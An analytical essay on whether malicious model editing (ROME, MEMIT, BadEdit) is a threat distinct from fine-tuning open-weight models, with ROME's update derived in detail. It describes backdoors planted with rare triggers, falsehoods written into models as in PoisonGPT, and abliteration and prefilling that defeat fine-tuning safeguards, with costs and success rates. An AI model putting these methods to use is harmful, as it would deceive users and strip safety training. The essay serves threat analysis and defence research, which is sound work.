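# Is model editing a distinct threat when anyone with the weights can fine-tune?

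## What are model editing and fine-tuning, and what is in dispute?

Model editing means changing a trained language model's weights so that it gives a new answer on one subject, or behaves differently in one respect, while everything else stays the same. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model predicts the next word. Researchers developed editing as a repair tool, because facts go out of date and retraining a large model to correct a few of them is expensive. But the same tool can plant a false fact, a stereotype or a hidden instruction. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) called this use an "editing attack" in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* and proposed treating it as a new type of safety threat. The obvious objection is that anyone able to edit a model already has its weights, and so can fine-tune it, meaning train it further, on whatever they like.

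Many people have model weights because some developers release open-weight models, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, define as models whose parameters (another word for weights) the public can download. Most models called open source are open-weight, because the release leaves out the training data and the training pipeline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use almost the same definition and point out that users can run such a model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do. Users can also adapt the model and share the altered copies, which the developer cannot recall.

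### Fine-tuning and LoRA

The usual way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as training on additional data after the initial training, for a specific task or to make the model more useful in general. At each step, the model receives an example and a program computes the loss, a score of how improbable the desired output was. The program then calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. If Φ₀ stands for all the weights at the start, fine-tuning ends at Φ₀ + ΔΦ, and in full fine-tuning ΔΦ has as many entries as the model has weights. Each customised copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would take up about 350 gigabytes.

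Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a way to fine-tune with much less memory and storage. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a d-by-m weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and m columns. Here r is the rank of the addition, roughly the number of independent patterns in it. A rank-one matrix is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, so all its rows are multiples of one another. Hu and colleagues reported that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288. With r = 4 in a subset of the matrices, the file holding the change shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, the user can add BA into W₀, which leaves an ordinary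 model of the original size and speed.

### How ROME writes a fact

*Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which argues that editing poses serious safety risks, sorts editing methods into three families. Memory-based methods store the new fact outside the model's original weights and retrieve it when a relevant question comes up. Meta-learning methods train a second network to predict the weight change. Locate-then-edit methods pick particular layers and compute the change largely by formula. The literature on malicious editing mostly uses locate-then-edit methods, whose template is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). In one of that paper's examples, an edit makes the model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

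A language model of this type splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. The MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the token's current list of numbers into a vector k. The second, W, multiplies k to give Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as a lookup table in which k is the key and Wk the value. On this hypothesis, when the model has just processed "Space Needle", the key encodes the subject and the value carries what the model has stored about it, including the city it is in.

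"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used an experiment called causal tracing to choose which layer to rewrite. The researchers took 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, completed correctly. Adding noise to the subject's tokens cut the average probability of the right answer from 27% to about 8.5%. With the noise still in place, they restored one internal state at a time to its clean value and measured how much of the lost probability returned. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the roughly 18.6 percentage points lost, a surprisingly large share for a state so far from the output. MLPs mattered more than attention at that token. Restoring MLP outputs across a run of layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers chose layer 18, near the centre of the MLP effect.

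It is doubtful that the location matters much. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported differences between where causal tracing places a fact and where editing works. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, later found that in three newer models they could train a new fact into nearly any module of any layer with near-perfect success. Layer 18 is probably a layer where editing works well, rather than the place where the fact is stored.

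With the layer fixed, ROME needs three ingredients.

- The key k. The editor runs the subject's name through the model behind some twenty short random prefixes, reads off the vector that enters W at the last token of the name, and averages.
- The value v, the output that would make the model complete the sentence with "Paris". No formula gives this. The editor finds it by gradient descent, in at most 20 steps, adjusting the vector v while leaving the weights alone. A penalty term keeps the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the tower remains a tower.
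- The matrix C, which records which keys the layer ordinarily receives. If K is the matrix whose columns are those keys, C = KKᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys collected on Wikipedia text. An estimate up to a constant factor is good enough, since any such factor cancels in what follows.

The new matrix W′ is then

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

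Here C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and v − Wk is the gap between the output the editor wants and the layer's current output. The denominator is a single number, so L is a column vector that points along that gap. L times the row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, the output the editor wants.

The formula solves a constrained least-squares problem. Let V hold the values that belong to the existing keys K. Among all matrices that send k exactly to v, the formula gives the one that disturbs the old pairs least, meaning that it minimises the total squared error of W′K against V. Setting the derivative to zero gives (W′ − W)C = Lkᵀ, and multiplying both sides by C⁻¹ gives the update above. The requirement that W′k = v then fixes L. The derivation assumes that the trained W was already the best least-squares fit to its old keys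 and values, which training does not guarantee.

The phrase "a few chosen weights" can also mislead. In GPT-2 XL, the edited matrix has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, and the update can change every one of its slightly more than ten million entries. The change is small in that it affects only one matrix and can be described with 8,000 numbers (one column and one row).

ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, by the same group, extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit further restricts the change to directions in which a sample of keys worth preserving has almost no component.

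### Why an edit is precise, and why it leaks

A two-dimensional example shows both effects. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so the layer returns every input unchanged and weights all input directions equally. Let the key be k = (1, 0) and the desired value be v = (0, 1).

Before the edit, Wk is (1, 0), so the gap v − Wk is (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, so L is also (−1, 1). The update L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ is the matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to the identity gives W′, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

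| Input | Output before | Output after | Share of the full change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | 0.6 |

The edited key k gets its new value. The output for (0, 1) doesn't change, because that input is at right angles to k. But (0.6, 0.8) lies partly along k, so its output moves by (−0.6, 0.6), which is 0.6 times the change intended for k alone.

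In general, the edit shifts the output for an input x by L multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀx, which is zero only when x is at right angles to C⁻¹k. The edit is precise because a layer with thousands of dimensions has room for most keys to be nearly at right angles to C⁻¹k. Related subjects tend to have similar keys, so the edit is more likely to affect the output for a tower in Seattle than for a soup recipe.

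C can move the leak from common inputs to rare ones, but it does not eliminate it. Suppose the layer receives inputs along (0.6, 0.8) ten times as heavily as inputs perpendicular to it, so that C has rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76). The same calculation then gives a shift at (0.6, 0.8) of about 0.09 of the change, down from 0.6. At (0, 1), where the plain version caused no shift, the shift is now about 0.64 of the change, in the opposite direction.

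### How researchers score edits and attacks

Researchers judge an edit by three scores. *Efficacy* measures whether the edit works on the target question, *generalisation* whether it carries over to rewordings, and *specificity* whether it leaks into unrelated answers. Chen and colleagues use the false claim that vaccines contain microchips as their running example. They test efficacy by asking "What do vaccines contain?" and generalisation by asking what people claim vaccines contain. They add a score for *portability*, which tests implications of the edit, for instance by replacing "vaccines" with "immunizations".

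Papers use the same names for these measures but define them differently. Chen and colleagues measure the share of the model's answers that match the planted claim in meaning. On CounterFact, the dataset of false statements that Meng and colleagues built, an edit counts as effective if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. That test is easier to pass, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

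Specificity depends even more on the choice of test. On an older benchmark, zsRE, which checks one randomly drawn unrelated fact per edit, GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% both before and after ROME edits. Meng and colleagues warn that this test is insensitive, since a random fact is seldom near the edited one. CounterFact therefore tests neighbouring facts. For example, if the edit moves a Turkish university from Ankara to Glasgow, the questions concern other institutions with headquarters in Ankara. ROME edits leaked modestly into these neighbouring facts, lowering the score from 78.1% to 75.4%, with efficacy at 100% and generalisation at 96.4%. The score misses smaller shifts of the (0.6, 0.8) kind, because it counts only cases where the wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one.

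Two more terms come from computer security. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular string of characters. Youssef and colleagues give the example of a bank whose language model approves every loan applicant who includes the trigger and assesses all others normally. The *attack success rate* is the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended output appears. For a backdoor, those test inputs all contain the trigger, so the rate does not measure how the model behaves without it. Careful studies report that separately.

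### Where editing shades into fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes many small steps over many examples, while model editing as described so far is a single calculation, but researchers do not always separate the two. Of the three methods that Chen and colleagues test as editing attacks, only ROME is a locate-then-edit method. Another is plain fine-tuning, restricted to one layer and stopped early. The third, in-context editing, puts the false claim into the prompt and changes no weights. Some of the published evidence on "editing attacks" is therefore evidence about fine-tuning, and does not show that editing can do something fine-tuning cannot. Yang and colleagues go further and argue that fine-tuning, run properly, is a leading method of model editing. For one of their models, LLaMA3-8B, their recipe trains only the second MLP matrix of layer 22, which is the same kind of matrix that ROME rewrites.

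The mathematics overlaps as well. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), which introduced a meta-learning editor called MEND, relies on the gradient for an MLP's weight matrix from a single example (strictly, a single token position) being a rank-one matrix, the product of an error signal and the layer's input. One step of fine-tuning on one example is therefore a rank-one change, like a ROME edit. If the two-dimensional layer above is trained on the single pair of k and v, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of one, the first gradient step adds (v − Wk)kᵀ to W, which gives the same matrix that ROME computed. In practice, the two methods differ because fine-tuning takes many steps, its loss is based on output words rather than a target vector, and a plain gradient has no C to limit the effect on the layer's usual inputs.

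LoRA is even closer to ROME. Its update BA is low-rank by construction, and at r = 1 it would be a ROME edit if B equaled L and A equaled (C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Youssef and colleagues distinguish the two by their effect on parameters: LoRA adds about 1% new parameters and modifies none of the originals, while ROME adds none and modifies at most 1%. That description fits LoRA only before the user merges the update into the model. Hu and colleagues point out that the merged model has no extra parameters and runs no slower, so this difference no longer exists for anyone who receives only the merged weights.

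Refusal removal, which stops a model from declining harmful requests, also blurs the distinction between editing and fine-tuning. Attackers have long done it by fine-tuning, but it can also be done by changing the weights directly. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, calls the direct method "a fine-tuning-free weight edit", although it changes a general disposition rather than a particular fact.

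The dispute is confusing partly because "fine-tuning" refers to a procedure, gradient descent on examples, while "editing" refers to an aim, changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. A person can pursue that aim by fine-tuning. A narrower comparison is more informative: locate-then-edit methods, with their computed update and protective C, against whatever gradient training an attacker would otherwise have used.

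### What "distinct" could mean

Whether the narrower comparison matters for safety is a question of *marginal risk*, the risk a technique adds beyond what attackers could do without it. Kapoor and colleagues brought this way of thinking into the debate on open models, adapting it from threat modelling in computer security. They asked how far open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search, and they set out six things an analysis should supply:

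1. the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
2. the risk that exists already, without open models;
3. the defences that exist already;
4. evidence of the added risk;
5. how easily defenders could adapt to it;
6. the uncertainties and assumptions behind all this.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the list and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary analyses, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, since such tools were old and defenders used them too. They judged the risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could fine-tune open models to depict a specific person and give the result to others with no skill.

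By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by its marginal risk. That standard has proved harder to apply than to endorse, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

Kapoor and colleagues mostly compare a world with open models to a world without them, though they allow for other baselines. Editing needs a different baseline because the weights are already public, and an attacker who does not edit the model can fine-tune it. Kapoor and colleagues list the ability to "fine-tune away" a model's safety training among the consequences of releasing weights. An edited model that spreads a medical falsehood is plainly worse than an untouched one, but it may be no worse than a copy fine-tuned to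 spread the same falsehood. Finding out whether it is worse requires comparing the edit with a competent fine-tune aimed at the same target, not just demonstrating that the edit works.

Even with the baseline fixed, people can mean three different things when they call editing a distinct threat:

- Editing lets attackers do something new, such as plant a falsehood so narrowly that no fine-tune could match it.
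- Editing makes an existing attack cheaper in money, data, time or skill.
- Editing calls for different defences, because protections built with fine-tuning in mind do not stop it or do not reveal it.

These claims can be true or false independently, and they need different evidence. Editing could take fewer resources than fine-tuning and still change little, if a lack of resources was never what held attackers back. The novelty claim is the hardest to defend, since a single fine-tuning recipe that achieves the same result refutes it. The claim about defences could be true even if the other two are false, because an attack that is neither new nor less demanding of resources can still get past a safeguard that its designers tested only against gradient training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) at least hints at this, having found that defences designed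 for fine-tuning attacks gave mixed results against backdoors planted by weight editing.

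## Why do some researchers call editing a separate threat?

In 2025, at the leading machine-learning conference ICML, Youssef and colleagues presented the fullest case for treating editing as a separate threat. They argue that editing has properties that suit attackers, that researchers have already demonstrated malicious uses, that the websites hosting models do not check what uploaders have done to them, and that the public and regulators give the problem little attention. They also argue that the characteristics of editing create "novel risks" unlike those of ordinary cybersecurity or other parts of AI safety. That claim has to rest on the properties of editing, because unchecked uploads and inattentive regulators help anyone who tampers with a model, whatever method they use.

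### What makes editing attractive to an attacker

Youssef and colleagues describe editing as accessible, affordable, performant and stealthy. They call it accessible because free libraries such as EasyEdit put many editing methods behind one interface, with worked examples, so someone with little programming experience only has to write down the facts to change. They don't compare these libraries with the free software for fine-tuning, which is probably at least as widespread. "Affordable" refers to data and running time, since most methods need a single example of the new fact and, once set up, run in seconds or minutes.

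"Performant" covers efficacy, generalisation and specificity. Their example is ROME, which reached 99.8% efficacy and 88.1% generalisation on the zsRE benchmark when applied to GPT-2 XL. They add that traditional methods such as fine-tuning overfit and make a model forget other things. That remark matters because it is one of the few places where they compare editing with the attacker's alternatives. The papers they cite for it include those that introduced MEND and IKE (an in-context editing method), written by researchers who had an interest in showing that their methods beat fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues have since blamed fine-tuning's bad reputation as an editing method on the way researchers had been running it.

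"Stealthy" is the most ambiguous of these words. In the paper it means that an edit leaves irrelevant knowledge and general abilities intact, which is close to specificity, already counted under performance. In a summary for lay readers, Youssef and colleagues instead call editing methods "difficult to detect". That is a different property, because an edited model can pass every general test and still be easy to detect by comparing it with the original file. Youssef and colleagues also report that simple classifiers, given a model's internal states and output probabilities, can distinguish edited facts from unedited ones, especially after locate-then-edit methods, which many published attacks use. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) describes a way to recover the content of an edit from the weights before and after it, provided that the investigator knows the editing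 method and has a list of candidate facts.

There is better evidence that edits can go unnoticed in a model's behaviour. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) covers edits that plant false facts, biases or unsafe behaviour in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. After five successive edits per dataset, the models' average scores on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning were largely unchanged. But the researchers include fine-tuning among their editing methods. They group it with ROME as a method that changes weights, and note that such methods disturbed the scores more than in-context editing did. Their result supports the worry that narrow tampering can leave benchmark scores intact, but it doesn't show that editing is stealthier than a narrow fine-tune.

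### One example against hundreds

To show how editing differs from ordinary adaptation, Youssef and colleagues use a table to compare five editing methods with full fine-tuning and thirteen kinds of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which use less compute and include LoRA. These are some of the rows.

| Method | Kind | Examples needed to change one fact | Weights added | Original weights changed |
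|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Thousands or more | 0 | 100% |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning | Hundreds or more | About 1% | 0 |
| BitFit | Fine-tuning | Hundreds or more | 0 | About 0.01% |
| MEND | Meta-learning editor | 1 | 0 | Up to 4% |
| IKE | In-context editing | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| ROME | Locate-then-edit | 1 | 0 | Up to 1% |
| MEMIT | Locate-then-edit | 1 | 0 | Up to 3.4% |

Another column lists a grade for how much extra computing each method adds whenever someone uses the model, on a five-level scale from none to high. The grades are not based on timings.

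The percentages are approximate counts or upper bounds that anyone can check against a model's architecture. ROME's is about 0.7% for GPT-2 XL. The numbers of examples are less reliable. ROME needs one example because of how the method works, but "hundreds or more" is a round figure given for all thirteen less resource-intensive forms of fine-tuning. It probably reflects how many examples people use to adapt a model to a whole task, and changing one fact likely takes fewer. ROME's figure also leaves out the text used to estimate the matrix C, although an attacker would need to estimate it only once for a given layer. MEND similarly requires uncounted work, since someone must first train its second network.

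From this table, Youssef and colleagues conclude that users will struggle to tell an edited fact from one the model learned in training, because an edit adds no weights and does not slow the model down. They also conclude that an edit is hard to detect or trace because it changes so few weights. Neither point distinguishes editing from fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning and merged LoRA updates add no weights either. BitFit trains only the constant terms that a network adds after its matrix multiplications, so the share of weights it changes is about a hundredth of ROME's maximum. A defender who has the original file can find even a single changed weight.

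The remaining difference is that editing needs one example and fine-tuning needs hundreds, which could matter to an attacker who has little data. It matters less now that a language model can write hundreds of short texts on request.

### Published attacks and unchecked uploads

The malicious uses that Youssef and colleagues review are backdoors, bias, misinformation and jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. For backdoors, editing appealed mostly because it needs little data. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *BadEdit* that mainstream backdoor methods need substantial tuning data, whereas their edit needs as few as fifteen poisoned samples. Grimes (2025) gives a related reason for using ROME in *Concept-ROT*: it preserves a model's other associations "by construction", so the attacker needs no control data, meaning ordinary examples that keep the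 rest of the model's behaviour stable. That claim is too strong, because ROME edits leak into related subjects, but needing less control data is a real difference from plain fine-tuning.

The jailbreaking and bias results fit less well with the claim that editing is precise. Hazra and colleagues, whose experiments Youssef and colleagues summarise, used ROME to write an unethical answer into a model and found that it then gave more unethical answers on other topics. Chen and colleagues found that editing one gender-biased sentence into LLaMA 3 made it more biased in most other categories. An attacker may welcome this spread, but it weakens the argument that edits are stealthy because they are specific. A model that has become generally less ethical is easier to notice than a model with one false fact edited in.

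Ju and colleagues describe a misinformation attack on groups of language models that talk to one another, which requires fine-tuning as well as editing. They first fine-tuned some of the models to be more persuasive, using direct preference optimisation, which rewards preferred answers over rejected ones. Then they wrote false facts into those models with ROME, and the falsehoods spread to the unedited models as the conversation went on.

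Youssef and colleagues illustrate the weakness of model-sharing platforms with a scenario in which an attacker fine-tunes a model on a large news dataset to make it better at summarising articles. The attacker then makes a few malicious edits and uploads the model to Hugging Face, a site where people publish and download models. The platform does not check whether the model is solely the product of the training that the uploader describes. The scenario is plausible, but this attacker is already fine-tuning the model and could hide false articles in the news dataset instead. Editing would help only if the false articles worked less well than the edits or were easier to spot.

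A real upload of this kind predates the paper. In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, used ROME to make the open model GPT-J-6B name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They put the edited model on Hugging Face under a name one letter away from the original developer's. Its accuracy on a test of toxic language differed from the unedited model's by only 0.1%. Their company was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from, and a press report in the AI Incident Database called the exercise a "promotional stunt".

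Youssef and colleagues' argument about awareness covers both users and institutions. Users who notice a false statement in a model's output tend to blame the ordinary unreliability of AI, so they are less likely to suspect that someone planted it. The paper's authors credit the European Union's AI Act with recognising targeted malicious alteration of models, but find that most other rules deal with training and its data, if they deal with risk at all. They also find that Anthropic and the British AI Safety Institute concentrate on risks inherent in the models. They rate vulnerability to a maliciously edited model as low for companies that build or fine-tune models, medium for people who use them directly, and high for people who read the output without knowing where it came from. These ratings are judgements, and the reasons for them would apply equally if the attacker had used fine-tuning.

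### The alternative views and the replies

Youssef and colleagues answer three alternative views, one of which is that editing ruins models. A single ROME edit can occasionally make a model collapse, so that it predicts even ordinary text badly, and a long series of edits makes a model forget the earlier ones and eventually become unusable. They reply that other researchers have fixed the single-edit collapse with small changes to the method, and that most of the damage occurs with one family of methods, locate-then-edit. This reply seems good enough for judging the threat, because someone who wants to plant one falsehood doesn't need a long series of edits.

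Youssef and colleagues respond to another objection, that the danger is small because most people use closed services such as ChatGPT and Claude. They point out that journalists and privacy-conscious organisations prefer models they can run themselves, and that what these users write may reach many other people. They add that an employee of a closed-model company could edit its model. These are fair reasons to worry about tampering, but they also apply to fine-tuning, since such an employee could usually fine-tune the model as well.

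Youssef and colleagues address the view closest to the present dispute, that "knowledge editing does not introduce novel risks". On this view, unedited models already contain biases and possibly backdoors, and already produce misinformation, so editing only amplifies problems that users should be guarding against anyway. Youssef and colleagues concede that the malicious uses are not exclusive to editing, but reply that the harms can be "more targeted and severe compared to unedited LLMs". They add that many methods for detecting bias and misinformation look for systemic patterns, which an edited model may not show.

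This answers a weak version of the objection, because it compares edited models with untouched ones and leaves out models that the same attacker has sabotaged by fine-tuning. Extending the point about systemic patterns to fine-tuned models would require the extra premise that a fine-tune aimed at a single falsehood leaves a wider trace than an edit does. Youssef and colleagues remark that fine-tuning overfits and causes forgetting, which could partly support that premise, but they don't use it here. They also offer no experiment that compares an edit with a careful fine-tune with the same malicious target.

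### Remedies that cover both attacks

The defences that Youssef and colleagues propose support the same conclusion. A central one is verifiable model updates, meaning a check that a published model really is the result of the fine-tuning its uploader claims. They say explicitly that the check should apply to fine-tuning and adapters (small added modules) as well as to edits. Otherwise, an attacker could evade it by mixing the falsehood into undeclared training data.

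Such checks are hard to build. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that outsiders have no practical way to verify that published weights came from a published dataset and training process, partly because repeating a training run does not produce identical weights. One partial exception is attested training, in which secure hardware certifies what ran on it. Researchers have shown it to be viable only for small models and for fine-tuning, but fine-tuning is the case that matters for a modified model on a sharing site. Users would still have to trust whoever vouches for the hardware.

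A simpler way to detect counterfeits is to compare a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) with the original's, although Zingg and colleagues warn that not everyone knows to do this. A mismatch reveals any altered copy, whether the attacker edited or fine-tuned it. The check would not help with the news summariser, because its uploader openly says that the model has changed, so its hash should differ from the original's.

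Some of the other proposals are specific to editing, such as tools that infer from the weights which facts an edit changed, and methods for undoing edits. Youssef and colleagues also suggest models that lose their general abilities when someone edits them without a private key. This protection would have to resist fine-tuning too, or an attacker could fine-tune the model instead. Their voluntary badge for uploaders who declare their edits would reward honest uploaders, but a malicious one could decline to take part or lie.

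### The opposing argument, premise by premise

The objection that Youssef and colleagues leave unanswered runs as follows.

1. Anyone who can edit a model has its weights, and so can fine-tune it.
2. Fine-tuning can produce the same harmful result.
3. Fine-tuning costs the attacker next to nothing.
4. Defenders can notice and stop a harmful edit at least as well as a harmful fine-tune.

Therefore, editing adds little to the risk.

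Few people have made this argument in print about editing attacks specifically. Researchers who work on refusal removal come closest. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) introduces a method that needs neither gradient-based optimisation nor a dataset of harmful answers. Its authors accept that this makes it more efficient than fine-tuning, but they "believe it does not alter the risk profile of open-sourcing models", because everyone already knew that fine-tuning could jailbreak them. However, the objection is easiest to make about refusal removal, and it may not apply to planting a single fact. Zingg and colleagues take no side, but their list of threats fits the sceptics' view because it mentions editing in brackets, as one example of how somebody might poison a model's weights before redistributing them.

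Researchers who call editing a separate threat make claims of differing strength. Chen et al. and Youssef et al. regard the threat itself as new, while Li et al. and Grimes put more weight on the data and effort that editing saves.

Anyone who can edit a model can nearly always fine-tune it too. Exceptions could include someone whose hardware can run a model but not train it, or someone who has only a few minutes with a stored copy. In-context editing is a definite exception because it doesn't require access to the weights. Youssef and colleagues mention that an attacker could use it to tamper with a user's prompts on their way to a remote model. But that attack alters messages and leaves the model unchanged, so it has little to do with open weights.

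Whether fine-tuning produces the same result as editing depends on what the attacker wants. The premise that fine-tuning can replace editing would fail if edits were markedly more precise than the best fine-tunes, or lasted longer. *Leveraging Association Context Retrieval in Knowledge Editing to Build White-Box Attacks* (2026) still treats it as established that locate-then-edit methods make more precise changes. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) reports ripple effects 5.2 times larger for fine-tuning than for editing, but it tested suppressing knowledge, not planting it. Yang and colleagues' results with better-run fine-tuning point in the opposite direction. On durability, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that edits often do not survive later fine-tuning, although malicious ones can. That would count against the premise only if facts planted by fine-tuning disappeared more easily.

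The premise about cost would be false if a competent malicious fine-tune required money, data or skill that real attackers lack. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that the cheap fine-tunes in the backdoor literature are unrealistic, and that a model attacked so naively would be unlikely ever to go into production. If so, editing should be compared with a more careful and more expensive fine-tune. But a cheap edit would have to meet the same standard, and passing a benchmark is not enough to show that it does.

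People who make the objection usually leave its premise about defenders unstated, and that premise is the most clearly doubtful one. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines TAR and SEAM, two safeguards that resist harmful fine-tuning. Two attacks that use no gradients raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% with the safeguard alone to between 16% and 97%. One attack, prefilling, writes the opening of the model's answer and changes no weights. The other, abliteration, edits the weights directly to remove refusals, and it can get harmful answers from a protected model where ordinary fine-tuning may fail.

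## How much money, data and time does editing save an attacker?

The sceptics' argument depends on malicious fine-tuning costing almost nothing. Youssef and colleagues, who call editing affordable, cite BadEdit, which makes fine-tuning look expensive by comparison because it inserts a backdoor with fifteen examples and 120 seconds of computing. The saving is large as a ratio but small in dollars, and BadEdit also reports a much cheaper fine-tune than the one in its main efficiency comparison.

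### BadEdit's original experiments

In 2024 Li and colleagues planted backdoors in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. The trigger, a rare string of letters, was meant to make the model label a film review as negative, file a news story under sport, give Hungarian as someone's mother tongue, or express dislike of whatever topic the user raised.

ROME can't plant this kind of backdoor without modification, because it writes to a single key and the vector that represents a trigger changes with the surrounding sentence. BadEdit therefore takes a separate key from each of fifteen poisoned examples. It also writes in the correct answers for clean examples, to protect ordinary performance on the task. It edits three neighbouring layers and adds the examples in batches, because the model learned the pattern less reliably when they were all added at once.

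The backdoors worked on 96% to 100% of triggered inputs across the four tasks and both models. On three larger models, Falcon-7B and the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, they worked on 92% to 100%. Side effects were small. GPT-2 XL classified 57.8% of clean film reviews correctly both before and after the edit, and its score on CoQA, an unrelated question-answering test, fell from 44.5 to 44.3.

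Li and colleagues compared BadEdit with three attacks based on fine-tuning. BadNet trains the whole model on poisoned examples, LWP trains only some layers, and logit anchoring trains the model while keeping its outputs close to those of a clean copy. Given the same fifteen examples, these attacks reached success rates of 74%, 91% and 55% on the film reviews with GPT-2 XL, and they damaged the model far more than BadEdit did.

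The edited backdoors also survived later training. After three passes over the full clean training set for the task, they still worked on at least 99.9% of triggered inputs in GPT-2 XL and on 85% to 89% in GPT-J. After training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, they worked on 82% to 99.9%. The fine-tuned backdoors fell to between 0% and 51%, but these had been trained on fifteen examples and many were weak from the start, so the comparison is weak evidence of how long a well-trained backdoor would last. These are first results, and other researchers retested BadEdit in 2026.

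The tasks were also easy. When "Bad" replaced "Negative" among the answer options in the film-review test, the success rate dropped to about 60% in both models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test harder tasks, such as answering questions about a whole document.

### The bill in dollars

For the efficiency comparison, Li and colleagues gave the fine-tuning attacks the entire film-review training set of 67,349 examples. Full fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL on this set took 7,780 seconds and used 60 gigabytes of GPU memory, while the edit took 120 seconds and used 10.4 gigabytes.

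If the GPU rents for $2.50 an hour, the 120-second edit costs about $0.08 and the 7,780-second fine-tune costs about $5.40. The fine-tune costs about 65 times as much, a difference of $5.32. For GPT-J, the edit took 380 seconds and the fine-tune took 16,190, so they would cost about $0.26 and $11.24.

A different rental price would not change the saving much. The experiments ran on an A100. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median on-demand price of $1.94 an hour for that chip in November 2026, and at that rate the edit saves $4.13. On the newer H100, at $3.92 an hour, it would save only $8.34 even if the faster chip gave no speed-up.

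The larger problem is that 67,349 is the size of a dataset, not the number of examples a backdoor needs. Li and colleagues had also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on smaller samples before introducing their method. The costs below again assume $2.50 an hour.

| Method | Examples | GPU time | Cost | Attack success rate | Fall in CoQA score, relative to the clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit | 15 | 120 seconds | $0.08 | 100% | 0.4% |
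| Full fine-tuning | 15 | 200 seconds | $0.14 | 73.7% | 24.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 150 | 0.2 hours | $0.50 | 89.5% | 27.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1,500 | 0.5 hours | $1.25 | 97.4% | 26.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 67,349 | 7,780 seconds | $5.40 | 99.3% | 29.0% |

With the same fifteen examples, editing took 80 seconds less than fine-tuning and cost six cents less. For $1.25, an attacker could have used fine-tuning to install a backdoor that worked 97% of the time.

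The edit's main advantage was the quality of the resulting model. Every fine-tune lowered the model's CoQA score by about a quarter (from 44.5 to 33.4 with 15 examples), which a careful user might notice. The loss was roughly the same with 15 examples as with 67,349, so a shortage of data probably didn't cause it. The more likely cause is the training recipe, which retrained all the weights on a single narrow task, and better recipes exist. BadEdit shows that one edit beat one crude fine-tune on the same tiny budget, but it doesn't show that a better fine-tune would have been beyond an attacker's means.

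The saving in data shrinks in a similar way. The film reviews are public, so the attacker can get all 67,349 in one download. For a target with no public dataset, Li and colleagues suggest having ChatGPT write the examples. Fifteen may also be too few for large models. Li and colleagues found that with between 5 and 11 examples, BadEdit succeeded much less often on the 13-billion-weight Llama, the largest model they tested, than on GPT-2 XL. They infer that bigger models need more data.

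### When the ratio matters

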